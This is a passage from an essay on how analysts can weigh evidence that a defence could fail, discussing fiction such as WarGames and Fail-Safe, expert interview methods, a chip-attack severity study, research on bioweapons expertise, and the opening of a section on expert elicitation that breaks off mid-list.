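The odds rule gives a short version of the objection. The likelihood ratio of a story is the probability that somebody would write it if the defence can fail in that way, divided by the probability that they would if it can't. Suppose a studio is making a film about a vault robbery, and its writers have an 80 per cent chance of using a certain trick if it works on real vaults and a 78 per cent chance if it doesn't. The ratio is 80/78, or about 1.03. An analyst who gave the trick a 20 per cent chance of working before seeing the film should give it about 20.4 per cent afterwards.

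A method's appearance in fiction could even be slight evidence that it doesn't work, because real weaknesses are often boring and some writers leave out methods they know to work so as not to teach them to anyone. Fifty films with the same trick are hardly better evidence than one, because screenwriters copy each other.

The likelihood ratio for a scene can be well above one only if the writers are willing to drop scenes that they learn couldn't happen. Some writers do consult experts. Suppose an expert would call a scene realistic with probability 90 per cent if it could happen and 20 per cent if it couldn't, so that the expert's approval has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Suppose the writers keep 90 per cent of the scenes that the expert approves and 50 per cent of those that the expert rejects, because the plot needs them. The scene then reaches the screen with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1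 × 0.5 = 0.86 if it could happen, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 if it couldn't, a ratio of about 1.5. In this example the film conveys only part of the information in the expert's judgement, so an analyst who can speak to the expert directly learns nothing more from the film.

### What fiction can contribute

Wei Dai's *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010), the best reply to Yudkowsky, concedes most of this but argues that fiction can provide insight even if it provides little evidence. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would have no use for insight, because it would already have worked out every consequence of what it knew. People haven't done this, so a story can show them something they could in principle have thought of themselves.

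A main form of insight, according to the discussion under Dai's post, is a hypothesis that one hadn't entertained but that deserves a non-negligible prior probability. Such an insight corrects a failure to consider the hypothesis at all, which weighing the evidence more carefully would not have fixed.

Under the odds rule, an analyst who has never thought of a weakness has in effect given it odds of zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio leaves it at zero. A film that makes the analyst think of the weakness leads them to look up the base rate, which may be 1 in 5. The film isn't evidence that the weakness is likely, but it changes the analyst's estimate more than most evidence does.

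Dai and Yudkowsky agree that thinking of the right possibilities is most of the work, but they disagree about whether stories help. One commenter on the post said that in a sane world people would get their ideas from serious analysis of what could happen, not from whatever "weakly plausible setting" suited a story. Another agreed that analysis would be better, but answered that most readers would never have met certain ideas if they had waited for serious studies. A third had thought Orwell's *1984* offered an amazingly useful perspective, but said that in retrospect it had mostly made them paranoid. Dai accepts that readers need some skill in telling insights from distractions, and asks whether anyone can learn it.

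A story about a defence failing is probably more useful to people who haven't already thought about how it could fail. A locksmith would learn little about locks from a heist film, but a building manager might learn quite a lot if they had never wondered whether someone could use a tenant's key to make a master key.

Researched fiction can bring experts' knowledge to people who would never read their reports. David Kirby, who has studied scientists working in Hollywood, calls this "the WarGames effect" in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*. Scientists who advised on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, both from 1998, wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking asteroids seriously. Ian Lipkin worked on the pandemic film *Contagion* to alert people to the danger.

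Kirby also found that many of these advisers hoped to scare the public into supporting their cause with money or political backing. They may be right about the danger, but scientists who think it exaggerated have less reason to volunteer. Audiences can't tell which details came from the scientists. Lawrence Lasker, who wrote *WarGames* with Walter Parkes, says the real command centre they toured was nowhere near as exciting as the film's war room. A viewer who had heard that the film was well researched might have assumed that the war room was as realistic as the modem.

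### *Fail-Safe* and Sidney Hook

Novelists sometimes claim that their story is true to life. In *Fail-Safe* (1962), by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, an equipment fault sends American bombers to attack Moscow. Attempts to recall them all fail, and the president orders the destruction of New York to dissuade the Soviet Union from all-out retaliation. In their preface, Burdick and Wheeler said that such an accident might not happen in the way they described, but that the laws of probability guaranteed one eventually. Readers could judge this claim about real nuclear forces separately from the plot.

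The philosopher Sidney Hook argued in a short book, *The Fail-Safe Fallacy* (1963), that the novel *Fail-Safe* misrepresented the Air Force's safeguards. Under the actual procedure, bombers that reached a set point had to turn back unless they received an order to continue, so an ordinary communications failure should have brought them home. Hook also rejected the reasoning in the novel's preface, because an accident can be possible without being inevitable.

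Hook was right about the reasoning. If the chance of an accident is p every year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows. But if p is 1 in 10,000, the chance over fifty years is only about half of one per cent. The yearly chance can also fall. If it starts at 1 per cent and engineers halve it every year, the total chance of an accident never reaches 2 per cent, however long the forces exist. Saying that an accident will happen "eventually" therefore means little without an estimate of p and of how p is changing, and the novel contains neither.

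Hook's point about the safeguards is less conclusive, because a procedure describes how a system is supposed to work. In November 1979 a training exercise put a simulated Soviet attack on live warning screens, and in June 1980 a faulty chip caused further false alarms. Officers recognised the errors each time and no bombers attacked, so these events don't prove the novel right. They do show that equipment faults could start the alert process, and that safety then depended on people recognising the error. Hook's argument was stronger than Burdick and Wheeler's, but it didn't show that the risk was small.

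### Movie-plot threats and military planning

Bruce Schneier, who had defended the publication of Blaze's lock attack, described a related mistake in a 2005 essay. He wrote that officials guard against "movie-plot threats", specific and vivid attacks such as anthrax spread from crop dusters or a poisoned milk supply, because they can picture them. He argued that terrorists who find one plot blocked can choose another, so money is better spent on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the plot.

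The rule for precautions given earlier, p > c / (r × L), shows how strong this argument can be. To use invented numbers, suppose a terrorist attack would do $10 billion of damage, and the attackers have a thousand plots that suit them about equally well. Blocking one plot removes at most a thousandth of the risk, so spending $10 million on it would break even only if an attack were certain. An investigation unit that costs the same and removes a tenth of the risk is worth having if the chance of an attack is above 1 per cent. The argument fails where one target is much more attractive than the others or one attack would be much worse, so a government still has good reason to guard a store of nuclear material.

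Defence planners still use fiction. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) lists a think tank made up entirely of science-fiction writers, graphic novels about future threats at the Army Cyber Institute, and military academies that teach *Ghost Fleet*, a novel about a future war. There is a reasonable case for using fiction, because planners tend to prepare for attacks like the last one, and the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 counted a lack of imagination among the government's failures. But the popularity of these programmes is not evidence that they work. Showing that they work would take a record of weaknesses that planners found through a story and then confirmed, ideally compared with what the same people found without one, and New America doesn't cite any such record.

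One historical example is discouraging. Soon after Reagan's election, the science-fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle brought together dozens of authors and aerospace experts to advise on space policy. According to New America, Reagan took language from their reports for his 1983 speech proposing a shield against nuclear missiles, and hardly consulted his own experts. A White House technical adviser later called the proposal "content-free" because it challenged scientists to invent something without saying how. Two other science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, thought the shield technically impossible. The government spent billions of dollars on it, with few missile interceptions to show for it. Although the group that advised Reagan included experts, his speech described a result without explaining how to achieve it.

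Schneier's criticism and the planners' practice are compatible up to a point. Stories are an inexpensive way to think of attacks. An agency wastes money when it pays for a defence against one story's plot without first asking whether the attack would work and what similar attacks are possible.

### *WarGames*

In *WarGames*, a teenager has his modem dial one telephone number after another to find other computers. One that answers belongs to NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. He thinks he has found a new game and starts a nuclear war in it. The computer, which also controls real missiles, nearly launches them. The film therefore contains two claims about failure, either of which could be true without the other. One is that an outsider with a telephone line can get into a sensitive military computer. The other is that a computer in charge of weapons can start a war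 by mistake.

Lasker and Parkes doubted the remote-entry claim. A hacker had told them about automatic dialling, but they assumed the military kept its computers off public telephone lines. Lasker lived near RAND, and its press office put him in touch with Ware. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, says that Ware had helped to design the software for the real NORAD computer. Ware told the writers that the machine was supposed to be closed, but that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a connection open, so anyone who dialled the right number could get in. Lasker tells much the same story in the MEL Magazine interviews.

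Ware's remark, like the example of university users whose settings let in nearly everyone, is the kind of thing operators know and official descriptions leave out. It also describes a mechanism that someone could have checked. But it is one expert's recollection, passed on by people who were making a film, and neither Kaplan nor Lasker mentions a test.

The writers also got advice on the machine-war claim from General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, who met them after a tour. As Lasker remembers it, Hartinger loved the film's message about keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and complained that the Defense Department kept pressing him to speed things up by taking people out of the process. He said there had been false alarms, but he slept well because he was in charge. This is some evidence of pressure towards automation, and evidence against the film's premise that a computer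 already had control.

#### Reagan's question

*The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), the White House's log of his movements, shows that the Reagans watched the film at Camp David on Saturday 4 June. Kaplan writes that the following Wednesday, in a meeting with advisers and sixteen members of Congress about arms talks, Reagan put down his notes and described the plot in detail. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey replied a week later, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

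The diary lists a meeting with congressional leaders about arms talks on Wednesday 8 June. The Los Angeles Times (1991), published long before Kaplan's account, places Reagan's meeting with Democratic congressmen two days after the film, which would be the Monday. The diary has no such meeting that day, but it has two on arms control with members of Congress on the Tuesday. The date is therefore slightly uncertain, but a suitable meeting clearly took place. A log of movements can't confirm what anyone said, though. The exchange with Vessey, and how he got his answer, rest on Kaplan's reconstruction from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. The host who interviewed Kaplan for WRVO's *'Dark Territory' Examines The Long History Of Cyber War* had heard the story before and thought it apocryphal. New America and MEL Magazine both repeat it from Kaplan's book, so they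 aren't independent evidence for it.

Reagan's phrase "something like this" could refer to either a break-in to the country's most sensitive computers or a computer malfunction that nearly causes a nuclear disaster. Kaplan takes Reagan to be asking about the break-in. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with the Reagans, remembers a different emphasis. In his account for MEL Magazine, Nancy Reagan broke the silence afterwards by asking "Could that really happen?", and she meant the malfunction. In an earlier article for The Washington Times (2018), Weinberg called the storyline "fanciful" but said that the film had stayed with Reagan, who worried about an accidental launch. If Weinberg is right, the president may have cared more about the malfunction, while the Pentagon answered the question about remote break-ins.

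#### Latham's grounds

Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense who dealt with the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's eavesdropping and code-breaking service. Latham had worked at the NSA. According to Kaplan, he answered as he did because he knew the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and that other countries could someday do the same to America.

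This argument about American computers is speculation, but it starts from observed cases. Latham knew that attacks of this general kind worked because his former colleagues carried them out. He had to assume that American systems had similar weaknesses and that an enemy could learn the techniques. There was evidence for the weaknesses. President Carter had been assured that his telephone calls travelled on secure landlines, but NSA technicians found that part of the route went by microwave, which outsiders could intercept. The assumption about the enemy was more doubtful. Kaplan says that many people at the NSA scoffed at the idea that a country as technologically backward as the Soviet Union could manage it.

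Latham also stood to gain authority from the problem, which gives an official a motive to call it "much worse than you think". He later drafted the directive that followed, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), known as NSDD-145. It put the holder of his post in charge of the committee that would set security policy, and made the head of the NSA the national manager for the security of these systems. Congress later overrode the NSA's new powers.

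Later events suggest that he wasn't exaggerating much. Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton that in an exercise around 1997 an NSA team broke into Defense Department networks using only equipment that anyone could buy. A few months later, somebody got into a large number of military networks, and officials suspected Iran or Russia. The intruders were two kids in California. The case closely resembles the film and proves that such a break-in was possible on military networks of the late 1990s, but it can't show whether anyone could have dialled into NORAD in 1983.

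#### What the directive supports

NSDD-145, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984, describes government and private computer systems as "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access, and related forms of technical exploitation". It adds that foreign nations make extensive use of the technology for exploiting these systems, and that terrorists and criminals could use it too. This supports a broad version of the remote-entry claim, though the directive mentions no particular break-in and much of it concerns eavesdropping. The published text, which omits at least one paragraph, does not mention computers launching missiles. Kaplan's account of Latham's reasons does not support the machine-war claim either. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, told MEL Magazine that the government responded to the film by putting more humans in control of weapons, but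 the directive does not mention any such change.

The film's part in producing the directive is also less certain than the usual story suggests. CIA's *NATIONAL POLICY ON TELECOMMUNICATIONS/AUTOMATED INFORMATION SYSTEMS SECURITY* (1983) is an early draft with a cover note dated 7 September. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, and the group had first met on 29 August to consider an NSA draft. The note does not mention the film or the president's question, but its author warned that including computers changed the policy's scope significantly. This addition came less than three months after Reagan's question, so Kaplan may well be right that the question prompted the work. But officials were revising an existing policy, and the NSA had its own reasons to want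 computers included.

Congress used the film more directly. New America reports that lawmakers watched clips of it at hearings on the first federal laws against hacking. A clip can quickly explain hacking to people who have never seen it. But as evidence that hackers could reach military computers, the film was only as reliable as the advice behind it, which came largely from Ware.

Ware was also connected to the officials. He served on the NSA's scientific advisory board, and Kaplan says that Ware and Latham were longtime friends and that Latham knew of Ware's concerns early on. Ware had advised the screenwriters and had probably influenced Latham, who answered Reagan for the Pentagon, so the Pentagon's judgment that the film was plausible was less independent of the film than it may have looked. Latham had his own experience at the NSA, so his view is some evidence beyond Ware's, but the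 film adds no further evidence.

Reagan's question got Ware's warning a hearing it hadn't had in sixteen years, which counts in favour of researched fiction. But checking whether the warning was true of NORAD would have required other methods, such as asking its officers whether they worked from home or dialling the base's numbers on a Saturday.

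## How practitioners are interviewed about weaknesses

An analyst in 1983 who wanted to check Ware's story about NORAD officers working from home would have had to talk to the officers, who had good reasons not to admit it. They would probably have said yes if asked "Is the computer secure?" Researchers who interview experts have found better ways to ask, and the most useful is to ask people to describe something that happened.

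### Before the first interview

The interviewer first writes down the failure claim, so that everyone answers the same question and their answers can confirm or contradict each other. At NORAD the claim might have been "an outsider who knows only the telephone number can get into this computer at a weekend". An officer who replied that nobody could launch a missile that way would not have denied the claim, which is only about getting into the computer. The wording also helps the interviewer decide whom to ask. For this claim, the best people to ask would have been the officers who took work home and the technicians who looked after the telephone lines, while the commander might have known nothing about access by telephone.

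Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, warn that employers tend to judge expertise by rank or years of service, which may have little to do with skill. Senior people are often too busy for a long interview, so the employer offers a junior instead. Some of the best practitioners dislike talking about their work. Experts may also avoid disagreeing with each other in public, which is a reason to interview them separately.

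The interviewer should recruit across employers and roles. People who trained together repeat the same stories, so interviewing ten employees of one firm may reveal little more than interviewing one. People in different jobs also see different faults. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes a study of the centres where companies watch their networks for attacks. The researchers interviewed both analysts and managers in the same organisations and traced the problems to the relationship between the two groups, which they could not have done by interviewing only one group. Another team interviewed 54 people with a stake in penetration testing, which means breaking into clients' systems with permission. Le also wants researchers to report how many people refused to take part. Refusals matter a lot in security because the people with the most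 to hide are probably the most likely to refuse.

A few pilot interviews show whether people understand the questions. In a study of bank fraud, for example, clerks might take "fraud" to mean only cases in which the bank lost money, and leave out every attempt they stopped. Finding this out after three interviews instead of thirty saves a lot of work.

### Asking about an event

During the Second World War, psychologists working on American aircrew selection began collecting accounts of particular successes and failures. Flanagan (1954) turned this into a general method in *The critical incident technique*. A critical incident is an episode in which somebody did a task outstandingly well or badly. Flanagan's reason for using extremes, quoted in the University of Warwick's *Critical Incidents* (2013), was that people can identify them more accurately than average behaviour. In security, an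 incident might be a break-in, an attack that a guard stopped at the last moment, or an alarm that did not sound during a test.

Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, added questions about what the expert noticed and how they interpreted it. The method grew out of interviews with fire commanders. In the model that Klein and MacGregor drew from them, an experienced commander recognises a fire as a familiar type, thinks first of the usual response, and considers another only if the first won't work. Someone who decides like this may find it hard to say why, so a general question about their reasons can produce a tidy explanation that they thought of afterwards. The interview therefore reconstructs what the person saw and knew at the time:

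1. The interviewer helps the expert to choose an incident in which experience made a difference, preferably from the previous three months. Mistakes are welcome.
2. The expert tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible.
3. Together they draw up a timeline, and often a map, showing what the expert knew at each stage.
4. The interviewer returns to each point where someone could have acted differently. The questions cover what the expert noticed, what they were trying to achieve, which earlier cases came to mind, what information they lacked, and what might have happened otherwise.

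One commander had ordered a crowd back because he remembered an earlier fire in which a billboard lost its supports and fell into the street. A general question about crowd safety might never have brought up that memory. Letting people finish their story also made them more cooperative, because they saw the interviewer as a listener rather than an interrogator. Klein and MacGregor thought people remembered such incidents quite well even after a year or more. That was only their impression, and vivid memories can be wrong, so it makes sense to compare the story with any logs.

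An account of an event is usually better evidence than an opinion because other people can check the date and place, and there may be other witnesses. In the first worked example, the locksmith's bare statement that one key was enough had a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose the locksmith instead describes doing it last March for a customer whom the analyst can telephone. If the claim is true, the chance that a locksmith would have such a story might be 45 per cent. If it is false, the chance that someone would invent a story so easy to disprove might be 3 per cent. The ratio is then 15, which raises the probability of the claim from 20 per cent to about 79 per cent, even before the analyst makes the call. If the locksmith has no story, the probability falls only to about 12 per cent, because many honest locksmiths would never have had a reason to try it.

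The number of incidents described in these interviews can't show how often a defence fails, because interviewers choose incidents that are unusual. Twenty people may each describe a break-in only because the interviewer asked each of them for one. Practitioners also can't describe incidents involving a weakness that nobody has yet exploited or noticed. To find such weaknesses, the interviewer has to ask the practitioner to go through a possible attack step by step, and the result is informed speculation.

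### Five questions

A short interview about a defence could use this sequence:

1. "Tell me about the last time this failed or nearly failed, from the beginning. If it never has, tell me about the last time you worried about it."
2. "How do you know what happened? Which parts did you see yourself?"
3. "What do you do about it now, at work or at home?"
4. "What does that cost you, and would you still do it if nobody required it?"
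5. "What would you have to see to change your mind?"

The first question is about the most recent case rather than the worst, because the worst is likely to be the least typical. The second separates what the practitioner saw from what they were told. An interviewer who asked it in the scam compounds would have learned at once that a worker's account of the fake investment websites came from a team leader.

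Interviewers use the questions about precautions to find out whether practitioners take a precaution out of habit or because they believe a defence could fail. A caretaker who answers "I bought the bolt myself after finding the first door open" has given quite good evidence that the first door can fail.

The last question, about what would change the practitioner's mind, can tell the analyst which test to arrange. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, gives an example from physics in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such high measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western scientists thought the results were made up. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the Soviet scientists went to a British laboratory and got the same results there. The British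 scientists needed about a year of practice before they could do it too. If someone had asked them earlier what would change their minds, they would presumably have asked for a demonstration. They were experts and their disbelief was sincere, but it was evidence only that they couldn't get the results themselves.

### What distorts the answers

"How easily could someone get past the guard?" is a leading question because it suggests that getting past the guard is easy. Interviewers usually avoid this by writing neutral questions in advance and using the same wording for everyone. The first question in the sequence above would also be leading without its second sentence, because it would assume that there had been a failure.

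Hindsight makes failures look more predictable than they were. After a burglary, everyone in the office may remember that the back window was obviously weak. The interviewer can use the timeline to ask what each person knew the day before. Documents help more. A repair request for the window, dated a week before the burglary, is far better evidence that someone had seen the danger than anything that person says now.

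Secrecy can prevent a study altogether. Le cites an early paper on research into companies' security that mainly reported its own failed attempt to collect evidence. An interviewer can learn more by asking about the type of weakness but not the steps for exploiting it, and by telling people at the start that they may decline any question. A refusal isn't evidence of a weakness if company rules forbid all such answers.

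People who fear blame will often talk if the interviewer promises anonymity and keeps their manager out of the room. It may also help to ask what a less experienced colleague would have done, as Klein and MacGregor did when they explored the alternatives at each decision. The university users who let in nearly every address might have explained how "some people" got round the rule. But removing a name does not protect someone who can be identified from other details, such as the only night guard at a town's only bank, so the researcher may also have to change or omit those details.

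Commercial interest is hard to remove, so interviewers usually try to balance it. They ask what each person sells, then look for someone who would gain from the opposite answer. A product's maker and a rival who sells replacements have opposite reasons to mislead, so anything they agree on is more credible. Asking a seller which customers don't need the product can also help. A locksmith who says that people with nothing worth stealing don't need a new lock is easier to trust on other questions than one who says everybody does.

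### Recording, coding and stopping

Klein and MacGregor taped their interviews and checked their notes against the tapes. Researchers can use a recording to settle arguments about what someone said, but people may be more careful when they are being recorded. For a study of weaknesses, it may be worth not recording, and losing the exact words, to get a franker account.

Researchers then code the answers, labelling each passage so that they can compare interviews. Useful labels for a failure claim would be "saw it happen", "heard about it" and "thinks it possible". Le distinguishes two approaches. In one, the labels depend on the researcher's own interpretation, so it makes no sense to demand that a second person arrive at the same ones. In the other, coders follow a written codebook and report how well they agree. A codebook suits failure claims better, because it usually takes little interpretation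 to tell whether somebody says they saw a break-in.

The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Suppose two coders read 100 passages and each marks six as "saw it happen", but only two passages are marked that way by both. They agree on 92 per cent of the passages, but they would agree on about 88.7 per cent by chance, so kappa is only about 0.29.

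Le points out that kappa tends to be low whenever one label dominates, as one usually does in security research, and that a low kappa need not mean poor coding. In this example, though, it does seem to reflect a real problem, because at least one coder marked ten passages as first-hand evidence but both marked only two of them. The researcher should have both coders discuss the other eight before relying on any of those.

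Interviewers often say that they stopped at "saturation", when new interviews no longer changed the coding. Le objects that researchers use the word in several incompatible senses and should say which one they mean. The formula for a record without failures is also a useful check here. If a share q of practitioners know about a weakness and would mention it, the chance that it never comes up in n interviews is (1 − q)ⁿ. With twenty interviews, that chance is 12 per cent if one practitioner in ten would mention the weakness, and 36 per cent if only one in twenty would.

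The formula assumes that interviewees are a random sample, an assumption that fails when they are friends of the first interviewee. Rare knowledge can be the most important kind, so an analyst looking for weaknesses should keep interviewing longer than one studying what practitioners typically think. But for a possibility claim, the analyst can stop as soon as someone describes a sound case and the evidence confirms it.

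### Leaving out the dangerous details

Researchers have to publish the claim that a defence could fail and say how good the evidence is, but they seldom have to explain how to defeat the defence. A bank can learn what to check from the sentence "Two former clerks at different banks saw colleagues approve large payments without the second signature", which gives a fraudster little help. Researchers can name a class of product instead of a model, and leave out quantities, settings and the order of steps. They can also ask a practitioner who took no part in the study to check the draft for anything that would help an attacker. They should send the full account privately to whoever can fix the defence.

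The notes need protection too, since they could leak as Blaze's draft did. The simplest precaution is to ask only for steps that the failure claim depends on. Readers can't check withheld material, but an independent expert can partly make up for this by examining it and reporting publicly whether it supports the claim.

### Interviews about attacks on computer chips

Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *CRESS*, used interviews to help score the severity of attacks that involve reverse engineering a computer chip, which means working out its design from the finished product. Thieves may do this to copy the design, and other attackers do it to find secret keys or prepare for hidden changes to later chips. Four of the five researchers had already published a way of describing such attacks by category, such as who the attacker is and how much of the chip they have to understand. To turn each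 description into a severity score from 0 to 10, they needed to know how much weight each category deserved.

The researchers first considered questionnaires, but early tests showed that these missed the finer distinctions in a complicated subject. After some pilots, they held 21 structured interviews instead. They found specialists through publications, funded projects, industry associations and workshops. Many of the specialists were based in Europe, and their fields ranged from reverse engineering to chip design and failure analysis. A moderator followed a guide with neutral wording while a second person took notes. They made no audio or video recordings, so that people would speak more openly. Interviewees thought aloud as they moved labels on a shared screen along a scale from "not critical" to "critical". The researchers then converted the final positions to numbers between 0 and 1.

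Even so, misunderstandings spoiled two whole interviews and parts of two others, leaving 19 usable interviews for most questions. This is a decent reason to choose interviews over questionnaires, because people who misread a questionnaire usually leave no sign of it.

The spoken comments also explained a disagreement in the ratings. Most interviewees rated the end customer as a highly critical source of attacks, because malicious customers may be more common than malicious chip designers. Others rated the customer as uncritical, because a customer can tamper with only a few products while a designer can compromise a whole batch. The average rating of 0.74 therefore mixes judgements about how often attacks happen with judgements about how much harm each one does. The word "critical" was too vague to separate the two, and asking about frequency and harm in separate questions would probably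 have removed much of the disagreement.

Overall, the interviewees gave more weight to an attack's impact (0.84) than to how easily someone could carry it out (0.65). They saw no significant difference between three broad types of countermeasure, so the formula includes only whether a chip has a countermeasure, and a weak one counts as much as a strong one.

Hepp and colleagues tried the formula on six attack scenarios. The scores ranged from 2.17 to 7.36, while the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry standard, scored all six between 4.2 and 6.4 and rated them all "medium". The researchers conclude that their score is more expressive, but a wider spread alone doesn't show that, since random numbers would also be more spread out. Two of the scenarios are better evidence for the formula. CVSS gives the theft of a chip's design 4.9, but gives only 4.2 to a case in which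 the attacker also exploits a flaw in the design. The new formula scores them 2.17 and 3.91, which is the more sensible order.

However, nobody has compared the scores with a record of real attacks. Five of the 21 interviewees were the researchers themselves, and at least two of the others had written a paper with some of them. Le's list of common faults in such studies includes using panels made up of the researchers' collaborators and having the same experts supply a model's parameters and then validate it. The researchers also chose several of the formula's numbers themselves. The score is therefore reasonable evidence of what a group of specialists considers severe, but little evidence of how often chips are attacked successfully.

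The acknowledgements name all sixteen outside interviewees, although the published ratings are anonymous. Naming interviewees seems harmless when they are rating general categories, but it could get someone sacked in a study of particular employers' weaknesses.

### Former weapons scientists

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who study how weapons knowledge spreads, interviewed people who had worked in the former American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, including technicians, managers and administrators as well as scientists. They were testing a claim that American officials have often made since the 1980s, that biological weapons are easy to make because the materials, equipment and scientific papers are openly available. The claim was speculation, but if it is right, guarding a few materials is a poor defence.

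Soon after someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former weapons scientist in Russia whether terrorists could make such a weapon. She says in her Hear This Idea interview that he first told her it would be easy. She then asked him to explain how terrorists would manage each stage of the process. At every stage he thought of something else they would have to know or obtain, and he realised that no single person would have all the necessary skills. By the end he had decided it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

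The first answer was an opinion about a task whose difficulties the scientist had stopped noticing. The second was better informed but not conclusive, because asking what terrorists would need at each stage invites a list of obstacles, and almost any project seems harder once its parts are listed. A fairer interviewer would also have asked how a group might get round each obstacle or do without that stage.

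The interviewees' accounts of their own careers are stronger evidence because, although they are recollections, other people were there and could contradict them. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the Americans said they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough. One Soviet facility, founded in the 1970s, recruited leading civilian scientists and had training from people who already had the expertise, but still took about five years to develop it.

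Vogel, in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, discusses a well-known 2002 virus experiment at a civilian laboratory, the publication of which alarmed policymakers. Other people failed to repeat the experiment, even with free access to the materials and written instructions, because they lacked a hands-on skill that the original team had acquired by practice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that one researcher learned the crucial step during about a year in the team's laboratory but could not reproduce it back home.

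Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that even a programme with the right information and experts can fail if its managers organise the work badly. Secrecy makes this worse because it stops people from talking to each other and passing on what they know. In a review of her 2014 book of the same name, Philip Egert notes that the covert programmes she studied also tended to choose people for loyalty rather than competence (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*).

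#### What counts as success

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, agrees in the same collection that the book disproves the myth that these weapons are easy to make, but complains that it contains no definition of what counts as making one. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet facility, and Hymans says it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet in the book, large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon dates to the late 1980s. Armies want a weapon that works predictably and spares their own troops, but terrorists may not care about either.

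This objection is serious. The interviewees had worked for governments, so when they talked about the years it took to succeed, they probably meant success by military standards. Their testimony is good evidence that published knowledge is not enough to make a reliable military weapon, but weaker evidence about the crude attack that many people who worry about terrorism have in mind. If the failure claim had specified the harm, it would have been clear from the start that these were separate questions.

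#### Whether the testimony is out of date

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Soviet one lasted until the early 1990s. People who believe in what Vogel calls "deskilling" say that automation has since made once-difficult techniques routine and available to people with little training. In its 2009 strategy on biological threats, the US government predicted that the barriers of expertise and cost would keep falling.

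Vogel replies that new tools have not removed the need for know-how and teamwork. One landmark genetics project, published in 2008, took ten researchers several years, with help from three companies. That example is only moderately reassuring, because doing something first is usually much harder than repeating it with mature equipment. Eden and colleagues ask whether the book's conclusions still hold given the precise gene-editing tools that appeared as it was nearing completion, and how anyone would know. According to a summary by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that new technology, including AI, creates problems of its own that take new expertise to solve.

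That has often been true and is a sensible starting assumption, but it extrapolates from older tools, and AI has improved a great deal since January 2024. Somebody who left a weapons programme decades ago knows how hard the work was with the methods of the time, but can't have seen what a beginner would do with today's. People who now train beginners in ordinary laboratories are better placed to answer that, preferably through questions about the last few beginners who got stuck and what finally helped them.

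## How expert judgement is turned into probabilities

Interviews about unusual incidents can show how a defence fails, but not how often. Suppose a bank is deciding whether to add a second check on large payments that customers request by telephone. It asks two fraud investigators how often callers posing as customers get past the present check, and both say "rarely". The first means one attempt in 50 and the second means one in 5,000, but nobody notices that they disagree because they used the same word.

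The difference decides whether the new check is worth buying. Suppose it costs $20,000 a year and would stop half of the successful frauds, each of which costs the bank $1 million. By the rule for precautions given earlier, the bank should buy it if it expects more than 0.04 successful frauds a year. With 20 attempts a year, one investigator's "rarely" means 0.4 successful frauds a year and the other's means 0.004. A frequency claim therefore needs a number and a range that shows how unsure the investigator is.

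### When elicitation is the wrong tool

*Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2022) describes expert elicitation as a method for critical decisions where data are absent or uninformative. The bank should therefore search its own records before asking anyone for an estimate. A claim that a caller could get past the check seldom needs elicitation, because the bank can pay a tester to ring up and try.

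Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain that the method suits questions that researchers cannot settle by measurement but on which experts have relevant knowledge. One example is how toxic a new substance is to humans, which researchers could measure in theory but not in practice, though they may have measurements from other organisms. The method is unnecessary for the speed of light, which physicists can measure, and unsuitable for the behaviour of a god, in which nobody has expertise. Elicitation also takes a lot of work, so it is worth doing only if some plausible answer would change the decision.

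One of their warnings, which matters a great deal in security, is that there may be no experts at predicting an outcome that depends heavily on how people behave. Fraudsters choose which banks to ring, and they may all switch to another trick next month. The bank can partly avoid this problem by asking how many of 1,000 attempts would succeed, instead of how many frauds there will be next year. The investigators know something about the success rate from past cases, and the bank can estimate the number of attempts separately.

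### Delphi studies

In a Delphi study, experts answer, see the group's anonymised answers and reasons, and answer again. A typical study goes like this:

1. The organiser decides who counts as an expert and how much agreement will end the study.
2. Each panellist answers the questions privately and gives reasons.
3. The organiser removes the names, summarises the answers and sends the summary to everyone.
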